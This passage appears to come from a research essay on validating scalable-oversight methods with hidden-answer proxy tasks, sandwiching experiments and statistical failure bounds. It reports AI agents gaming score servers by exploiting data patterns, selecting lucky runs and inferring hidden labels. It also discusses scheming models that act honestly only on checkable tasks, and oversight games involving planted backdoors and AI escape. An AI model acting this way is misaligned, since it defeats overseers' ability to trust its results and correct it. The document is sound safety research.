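*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its answers from public leaderboards, so its labels may contain the leaderboards' mistakes. It finds that small fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models. Both projects test which idea scores higher. That is easier to settle than whether an idea was worth pursuing or why it worked.

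None of these studies tested whether a model helped non-experts make better predictions. A sandwiching experiment could use the same questions, let participants consult a model, and withhold the results from both.

### Facts on record

A fact can also be on record even though people are bad at inferring it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) paired a blog post by a man with one by a woman and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the researchers could score the answers without a good human judge.

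Five annotators labelled 100 test pairs and were right 60% of the time. A model given other pairs with their true labels as examples reached 80%. It did much worse when the researchers instead labelled the example pairs with the annotators' answers, only 53.8% of which were right.

They wanted to know whether the model could reach 80% without anyone's labels. Their method looks for a set of labels that fit together, using this score:

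score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can infer each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts against contradictions. On the blog task, a contradiction would be to label post A as more likely than post B to be the man's, and B as more likely than A. The search works as follows:

1. It gives a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
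2. It picks another example and asks the model for the label that best fits the rest.
3. It changes labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. It keeps the new labels if the score rises, and sometimes even if it falls, so that the search does not get stuck.

The labels found this way also led to 80% accuracy. The annotators had been perfectly consistent but were wrong on 40% of the pairs.

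The researchers suspected a leak because their results were close to those from training on the true labels. They repeated the work on several datasets, copied the data into a new file without the labels, and had a colleague replicate the findings with a different model and separate code. These checks rule out the most obvious kind of leak, in which the true labels are accidentally used in training. But the blog collection has been public since 2006, so the model may have seen some of the posts along with information about their authors.

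Recorded facts also cover only what somebody thought to record, and a personal preference may not be recorded anywhere a model could learn it. The researchers demonstrated this with a test that always labeled the poem mentioning the sun as the better of two. Their method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule.

When they used the method to help train a general chat assistant, they had no hidden ground truth to score it against, so they relied on another Anthropic model trained to rate answers.

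### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The proof has to be written in a formal language, such as Lean's.

Specialists may need months to check a long proof, and they can miss a gap. A proof-checking program isn't affected by fatigue or a confident tone, so it can confirm proofs too long or too strange for any mathematician to follow. Its verdict is therefore the clearest case of an answer that doesn't depend on expert judgement.

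But the checker confirms only the formal statement, which may not match what the mathematician meant. For example, someone might want to prove a claim about every whole number greater than 5 and less than 50, but type "less than 5" by mistake. No number meets both conditions, so any claim about all such numbers is vacuously true, and the checker will accept a proof of it. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, which is usually much less work than reading the proof but requires knowledge of the subject.

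In a sandwiching experiment that uses a proof checker, researchers would have to hide only the checker's verdict. Its rules can be public, because knowing them doesn't tell anyone how to prove a theorem. The researchers could show non-experts an argument in ordinary language, let them question a model about it, and compare their conclusions with the checker's verdict. The theorems would have to be new, because a model trained on a published proof could answer from memory.

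Finding arguments that are certainly wrong takes more care, because a failure to formalise an argument may only mean that nobody has filled in the details. Researchers could use arguments for statements that have been formally disproved.

The main limitation is the subject matter, because no checker exists for the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues most. Those are fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. Proving a mathematical result, by contrast, is their example of a crisp task, one with clear criteria for success.

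### Errors that somebody has marked

Another option is to give overseers a solution that contains a known mistake. *FindTheFlaws* collects such solutions in five groups of datasets covering medicine, science, mathematics, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The overseer has to decide whether a solution is correct and, if it isn't, identify the error.

The researchers compared frontier models of 2024 and 2025 with human experts. In the table, an F1 score of 1 is perfect.

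| Material | Correct or flawed? Best model (F1) | Correct or flawed? Expert (F1) | Finding the error: best model | Finding the error: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether code works | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |

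Models outscored the experts in the medical comparison, but the result depends on which experts the researchers used. The human score comes from one clinician, while several clinicians had agreed on the answers in the key. For surgery, where the human score is a majority vote of three clinicians, people and models did about equally well.

When experts find and annotate the errors, the answer key depends on their judgement. If a model found a real mistake that all of them had missed, that finding would count as a false alarm. Labels for planted errors are more reliable, because the person who planted them knows exactly what changed. Even then, the key is incomplete if the original solution contained other mistakes that nobody marked.

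Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *FindTheFlaws* warns that introducing flaws is partly artificial, and that the mix of errors may differ from what a deceptive model would produce. Someone who changes one step in a correct solution may leave later steps that no longer fit, whereas a model that misunderstands the problem can make a mistake that is consistent with the rest of its answer. Training on human ratings also tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss, and a person planting errors has no comparable way to select for them. The catch rate for planted errors is therefore probably higher than it would be for natural ones.

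The error annotations are also useful because an overseer can reject a flawed solution without knowing what is wrong with it. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at finding the error. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict about a piece of code for the wrong reason. The best model identified the problem in 40% of them, and human experts in 26%. Scoring only the verdict would have counted all of these arguments as correct.

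*FindTheFlaws* used a language model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and this method may favour some ways of describing an error over others. The datasets are also public, so a newer model may have been trained on both the flawed solutions and the annotations.

### Research questions with unpublished answers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, went further and used questions from research that was not yet public. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one agent per question. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full web access.

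The agents could not look up the findings, because nobody had published them. They completed the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help, but made little progress on the research questions. The original authors then reviewed the agents' two papers as conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways.

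This design hides the answers well, but the score still comes from expert judgement. Kirgis and colleagues list the lack of an objective ground truth among its limitations. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they might have undervalued a different approach. They were also best able to notice that an agent had drawn a large conclusion from a few failed tests.

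Kirgis and colleagues consider anonymous peer review a complement to their method but a weak measure of research ability. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second attempt. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes.

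The experiment included a small test of AI oversight, because the agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. The agents' reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. To measure whether AI reviewers can recognise good research, the researchers would also need papers that deserved acceptance.

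Questions with unpublished answers are scarce, and each works only until its paper becomes public. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because detailed review takes experts days. One of the two became public after the experiment, so a future model may have been trained on its findings.

Preparing tasks with fixed answers can take a lot of work. For *ASI-Bench*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with over 1,300 research ideas and kept 60, each with reference results and a program that scores an agent's output. Reviewers checked every task for leaked information and for shortcuts that could let an agent score highly without solving it. The work took more than 31,000 hours, or over 500 hours per task.

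Scores can depend heavily on how much a task reveals. In *ASI-Bench*, agents averaged 50.9 when given full instructions for the method and 26.6 when given only the research goal and the data. Researchers running a sandwiching experiment on such tasks would have to decide how much of the method to show participants, since detailed instructions from the people who solved the problem are a form of expert help.

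### What happens when agents can keep checking their score

Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, even if nobody can read them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents received a very large number of scores. As in Burns and colleagues' experiment, the task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents tried to raise the performance gap recovered, a measure on which 1 means matching the strong ceiling.

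Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat replies, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, which took about 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and reached 0.97.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues removed all the true labels from the computers the agents worked on. An agent could send its predictions to a separate server as often as it liked, and the server returned the performance gap recovered. The researchers acknowledge that this made their test set essentially a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Such data no longer gives a fair estimate of how well the chosen method works.

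Luck alone can produce a good score when an agent tests many methods. Suppose it tries 100 methods that are all exactly 80% accurate and tests them on 1,000 questions. If chance affects each result independently, the best will appear to be about 83% accurate. If the weak model and the strong ceiling are ten points apart, the extra three points look like closing 0.3 of the gap.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without improving supervision. Some exploited patterns in the data, such as the fact that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they didn't need the weak model's labels or the strong model's judgement. Others repeatedly selected lucky training runs, or used changes in their scores to work out some of the hidden labels.

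None of the researchers had predicted these tactics, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten across hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully but relied on the same tactics.

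A better check is to try the finished method on data that was not used to develop it. The researchers took two of the agents' best methods for chat replies and applied them to mathematics and coding, allowing changes only to the settings.

| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Another leading method | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

On coding, the best method scored half what it did on chat replies, but still about twice the human baseline. These results are good evidence that the agents had found more than a way to exploit one test set. The drop also shows why the 0.97 should not be considered on its own. A trial on a much larger Anthropic model produced no clear improvement.

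New test data must lack the patterns that a method could exploit in the original data. The mathematics and coding datasets each came with a second test set of harder or different problems, meant to reveal methods that had learned only the original data. Methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on these second sets, because they contained the same patterns. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

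Access to scores can also distort comparisons with people. In a later study, Anthropic had an automated researcher look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. Anthropic reports that the automated researcher closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect performance. On deception, its best method did 20% better than the best proposal from 28 human safety researchers. But it had submitted more than 150 attempts, while the people had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results. Anthropic therefore does not treat this as a direct comparison.

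Sandwiching experiments with people have the same problem, but it develops more slowly. In the outer loop of Bowman and colleagues' protocol, researchers revise the oversight method after seeing how well it worked, then run the experiment again. If they reuse the same questions, they will gradually choose a method that suits those questions, even if no participant sees an answer. They can develop the method on one set of questions, but they need another set that they score only once, after they have stopped making changes.

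## From proxy tasks to work nobody can check

Suppose a team keeps a fresh set of hidden-answer tasks, scores its oversight method on them only once, and finds that assisted non-experts accept almost none of the model's mistakes. The team now wants to use the method on work that has no answer key, such as judging whether a new AI system is safe. To expect the same failure rate there, it has to rely on three premises:

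| Premise | What an experiment can do |
|---|---|
| The method's failure rate on the proxy tasks is below a stated level | Measure it |
| The proxy tasks resemble the target task in whatever makes oversight succeed | Test the resemblance between one proxy and another, but not between a proxy and the target |
| The model behaves the same way on both | Look for differences, without being able to rule them out |

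*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets similar requirements for safety tests of AI models. A test needs enough cases, the cases have to represent real use, and a good result has to reflect more than having learned to pass those particular cases. Adding cases helps only with the first requirement.

### No failures in 300 items

Count it as a failure whenever the overseer accepts a wrong answer. If the method fails on a share *p* of items, and the items are independent, the probability of getting through 300 of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

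p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A method that failed more often than this would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same bound. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, reports that 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials are needed to bring the bound below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. A single failure raises the number needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473.

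Passing a small test doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false positives among 20 components in one of its tests, but claims only that the false-positive rate is below 13.9%. It adds that this bound may not hold for kinds of component that were missing from the test.

In a sandwiching experiment, most of the 300 items may not test the overseer. If the model is right 95% of the time, only about 15 of its answers are wrong. By the same formula, an overseer who catches all 15 could still miss up to 18% of the model's mistakes on similar items. The 1% bound on accepted mistakes holds only while the model is rarely wrong. If the model were wrong on half of the target items, the same overseer could accept wrong answers on up to 9% of the target items.

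The items also have to be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero rates. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, so the number of attempts can't be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials. Sandwiching experiments have the same problem when many people judge the same few mistakes, as the freelancers did in Recchia and colleagues' second study.

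Finally, the bound applies only to the population from which the researchers drew the items. If they drew 300 medical questions at random from a large collection, drawing 30,000 instead would tighten the bound to 0.01%, but it would still apply only to medical questions in that collection.

### Just past the best expert

Cotra hoped that good oversight methods would keep working once models surpassed the experts. If a method had worked across subjects and levels of skill without relying on the experts' knowledge, she saw no particular reason for it to stop working when models went from slightly less capable than the best humans to slightly more capable.

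This argument is somewhat persuasive, because surpassing the best expert doesn't by itself change the model or its supervisors. A non-programmer who supervises a coding model is already judging work they couldn't do themselves, whether or not an engineer somewhere could still do better. The main change is that the researchers can no longer tell when the method fails.

But the argument covers only a small step. It gives much less support for trusting the method with a model far more capable than any expert, since researchers would have to take many such steps without being able to check any of the results.

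Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. Yudkowsky thought her continuity argument needed very careful hedging. He named several conditions that might hold during an experiment and change afterwards:

- The model may be too weak to understand human psychology in detail. A stronger model could be much better at misleading its supervisors.
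- The experiment may apply little optimisation, so that nothing searches very hard for answers that win approval. A harder search is more likely to find wrong answers that fool people.
- The environment may stay the same between training and testing. A very capable system could change it through its own actions.

He wanted researchers to list such conditions whenever they claimed success, but he still saw value in the experiments. If people who are easy to fool supervise a model and people who are harder to fool check the results, the check is informative as long as the model is too weak to fool both groups and the researchers don't try too many times.

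Cotra did not reply to these conditions in the published exchange, but the two did discuss how models generalise. Several rules can fit the same training data and give different answers elsewhere. For example, "give the true answer" and "give the answer the supervisors will approve" lead to identical behaviour wherever the supervisors are right. These rules give different answers only on questions the supervisors get wrong, which are the ones that matter on the target task.

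In her draft, Cotra called the assumption that models would never generalise in the way that seems natural to humans pessimistic. Yudkowsky answered that it aptly described everyone's experience with machine learning so far. Cotra replied that many researchers disagreed and could point to human-like generalisation in neural networks. She hadn't found their arguments very compelling but remained uncertain.

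Hubinger worried instead that a team trying to get good medical advice from a model would do a lot of engineering specific to medicine and might learn little about getting models to tell people what they know. He compared this with research on the game of Go, where researchers learn about AI from general methods but not from methods built around the details of the game. He preferred to work directly on getting models to answer honestly.

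Cotra agreed that the techniques should be general, with each task serving as a case study. But she feared that a project about honesty would drift towards correcting errors people could easily notice and avoid questions where the model knew more than people did. Hubinger thought this was a good point, though he still expected some useless product engineering. Their disagreement matters for interpreting sandwiching results, because a method tuned to one subject provides little evidence about any other, however well it scores.

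### Looking inside the model

Cotra also suggested a check that wouldn't rely on experts being better than the model. Researchers could build interpretability tools for studying how a model's internal workings produce its answers. They could first try the tools on AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any human, and see whether professional players learned anything new about the game. Hedge fund analysts could later use tools that had passed this test to examine a model that picks stocks better than they do.

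Go is a sensible place to start because the players could test what they had learned by playing. The same tools might not transfer to a stock-picking model. Cotra called the idea speculative, and in the exchange with Yudkowsky and Hubinger she doubted that tools resembling neuroscience would be enough when a model used concepts people didn't have.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, proposed that supervisors who could see a model's reasoning might select models that reach the right answer for the right reason. Cotra worried that selecting models that look good on the tools could produce models that only look good. Hubinger thought this risk was manageable as long as only the training process was working against the tools. He thought it was already too late if the model itself was trying to deceive them, so he wanted to use the tools during training to prevent such a model from developing.

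### How the method covers the overseer's weakness

Some researchers who run sandwiching experiments also say that anyone who claims a result will carry over should explain how the method makes up for the overseer's weakness and argue that the same mechanism will work on the target task.

Their example is an AI that drafts legislation. To judge a draft, an overseer has to read it carefully, predict its effects, and decide whether those effects would achieve the stated goals. If AI assistance can do the reading and predicting, it no longer matters if the overseer reads carelessly or forecasts poorly. The result then depends on how often and how badly the overseer misjudges whether the predicted effects meet the goals.

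With an account like this, researchers can test people on the remaining decision alone, using goals and effects similar to those in real legislation. The account also shows where the argument might fail, since people who leave the predictions to an AI still need some reason to trust those predictions.

A mechanism that helps on a proxy task can also fail to help on the work that task stands in for. Verified quotations helped judges in debates about stories hidden from them, but would help little in a dispute over whether experiments show that an AI system is safe if the judge had every document but couldn't follow the reasoning.

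### Every proxy can be checked

Bowkis and colleagues point out that if nobody can evaluate the results of a task, nobody can directly measure whether success on a proxy carries over to it. In their example, researchers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Good experimental design is hard to grade, so the researchers train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests instead. The two tasks look similar, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent can become excellent at predicting their results without getting better at designing good experiments.

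Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to justify relying on a proxy. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when performance will carry over, or get better at evaluating the target task, perhaps through scalable oversight. For sandwiching, the second is circular, because the proxy is meant to validate the oversight method.

Researchers can still practise the inference on tasks they can check. They might develop a method on medicine and law, predict its failure rate in chemistry, and then measure the actual rate. Such tests can expose overconfidence. For instance, when Anthropic's automated researchers applied their best method for chat replies to coding, its score fell by half. A long run of accurate predictions would be evidence that the team understands its method.

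Researchers choose proxy tasks because somebody can find out the answers, so every proxy still differs from the target task, whose answers nobody can check. If uncheckable tasks also tend to have some feature that makes oversight harder, such as a lack of feedback from which people could have learned good judgement, experiments on proxies will never reveal it.

Ansh Radhakrishnan argues in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that tasks people can check aren't necessarily easier than tasks they can't. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as research on the safety of advanced AI, and people may be better at evaluating it only because they have worked on it for longer. If so, researchers could choose proxies that are as difficult as the target, and the method would only have to carry over to a new subject.

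Radhakrishnan says he knows little about cryptography, and thinks the approach is less promising if the target resembles population ethics more than computer science. He also expects oversight will eventually have to carry over to harder tasks, though perhaps not until researchers have made a lot of progress with AI help. His reply weakens the assumption that every uncheckable task lies at the far end of a scale of difficulty, but it doesn't show that a particular proxy resembles a particular target.

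### Ten results that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues warn that using many proxies to compensate for weak evidence from each can create false confidence. They imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that a new AI agent is not scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

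Suppose a team thinks its oversight method is equally likely to work or fail on the target task. Suppose also that a method that would work on that task always passes a proxy test, while one that would fail has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the method passes ten independent tests, the probability that it would fail on the target task drops from 50% to about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten tests rely on one assumption, such as that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false. If it is false, any method will pass every test. After ten passes, the probability that the method would fail on the target is about 9%, roughly 90 times higher. Another thousand tests of the same kind would barely change that probability, and would be far less useful than one test that didn't rely on the assumption.

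Real correlations are harder to find than this one. Bowkis and colleagues trace them to AI agents that share training and data, human reviewers who share biases, and research that shares methods and concepts. Results can also depend on one another as a group when no two of them appear related. The team could simplify the calculation by asking an agent to pick a few decisive results, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that better techniques might come from safety engineering, where some methods explicitly map the dependencies between pieces of evidence.

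### When the model can recognise the test

The arguments so far apply even to a model that tries equally hard on every task. For such a model, Radhakrishnan thinks ordinary sandwiching experiments with hidden answers are an adequate test. If the subject is close enough to the target, researchers can run the test on the same model they intend to use instead of extrapolating from a weaker one.

A scheming model could defeat this test by answering honestly on the proxies and misleading people on the target, since it could probably distinguish subjects that people can check from those they can't. The researchers might see no failures in 300 proxy items, or in 300,000, and still have no bound on the failure rate on the target.

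Radhakrishnan therefore recommends a different evaluation for this case. A red team produces versions of the model that try to undermine the oversight method, and the other team has to use them and show that its method still works. The results don't rely on the model cooperating, but they assume that the red team is at least as resourceful as a real scheming model would be.

Kaur's analysis helps explain why a few attacks can be more informative than thousands of ordinary test items. Suppose an attack would succeed 90% of the time against a bad method and 10% of the time against a good one. A single failed attack is then about as informative as 4,400 ordinary items with no failures, if the ordinary items are used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But a failed attack provides no information if the attack succeeds equally often against good and bad methods. Kaur's rates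 are illustrative, and a team would have to estimate its own by attacking methods already known to be good or bad.

Radhakrishnan considered the red-team test too harsh for some methods. If a method examines the model's internal workings, the red team has to be allowed to alter those workings, and it may do so in ways that no real scheming model could. He saw no clear way to be confident that such methods would work on a scheming model.

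Cotra conceded that her projects weren't designed to detect a model that behaves well only during training. She thought smaller and less dangerous forms of this behaviour would probably appear first, giving researchers something to study. That is plausible, but it helps only if the early cases are clumsy enough for researchers to notice.

### Success as the gap grows

If researchers can't test oversight of a much stronger model, they might measure how it changes as the gap in capability widens and extend the trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with games between an AI overseer and an AI trying to evade it. They gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it turns a difference in ratings into a probability of winning:

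probability that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. They expected that a model below some minimum ability couldn't play the game properly, that above this minimum its skill would rise in a straight line with general ability, and that eventually further ability would bring no benefit. A simple counting game showed all three phases.

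They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the chain succeeds about 90% of the time. The table gives their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
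|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault that a model has planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. The estimates fall further as the gap widens.

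The models in these games are now far behind the best models, so the trends matter more than the exact figures. In debate, the judge's skill rose with general ability while the debaters' skill stayed about the same. In Backdoor Code, the attacker's skill rose faster than the overseer's. A team forecasting oversight of AI safety research would first have to decide which of these games that oversight resembles, so its forecast would again depend on the resemblance premise.

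The estimates also assume that every future model falls on the fitted lines and that no rating levels off, though Engels and colleagues' own theory predicts that ratings eventually will. The lines overstate overseers' success if overseers' ratings level off first, and understate it if their opponents' do. Votes for chatbot replies may become a poor measure of ability once voters can't tell which reply is better. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they produced deceptive behaviour by instructing models to deceive, and that the steps in a real chain might depend on one another.

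Other experiments give little reason to expect one curve to fit every task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested whether a checking model flags wrong answers better the stronger it is relative to the model it checks. Stronger checkers did significantly better on trivia questions, but there was no significant trend on MMLU's exam questions or school mathematics.

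It also matters whether success is measured in absolute terms or relative to a baseline. When *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used a stronger model to judge debates about programming problems, debate's lead over a single adviser shrank from 0.140 to 0.033 because the stronger judge was better at handling a single adviser. Conversely, as the gap between models and their judges widens, debate's lead might grow just because the judges are getting worse without it. Relative success could therefore rise while absolute success fell.

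### What an absolute standard can claim

If the overseers accept no wrong answers on 300 items, a team can claim with 95% confidence that, with this model and method, these overseers accept a wrong answer on less than about 1% of items from the same population. The answer key has to be almost perfect, since its errors would count as failures by the overseers.

Extending the claim to the target requires the premises about resemblance and the model's behaviour, and the team should say how confident it is in them. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that both are true, the test can't justify much more than 80% confidence that the 1% figure holds for the target. Testing a million proxy items wouldn't raise that limit, but a better argument about the mechanism or a serious attack that failed might.

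The team also has to decide whether a 1% error rate is low enough, and the experts' error rate may be a poor guide. Suppose the experts are wrong 10% of the time and the assisted non-experts match them. That may be acceptable for advice that someone will review later. But if a conclusion depends on 20 independent judgements all being right, overseers who are 90% accurate will get all 20 right only 12% of the time. At 99% accuracy, that rises to 82%.

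Fields can often tolerate a high error rate among experts because others find and correct their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science has progressed through such correction despite much poor individual judgement, but that the safety of advanced AI can't rely on it. If an assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. Overseers who matched the experts on each question would then be only as reliable as experts working without this correction.

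Other industries set their standards according to the harm a failure could do. Engels and colleagues cite American limits of one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. These are rates over time, so they don't translate directly into a share of wrong answers. But if a use of AI could tolerate only one accepted mistake in 10,000 items, a team would need about 30,000 independent proxy items without a failure to support that figure, and the figure might still not hold on the target.
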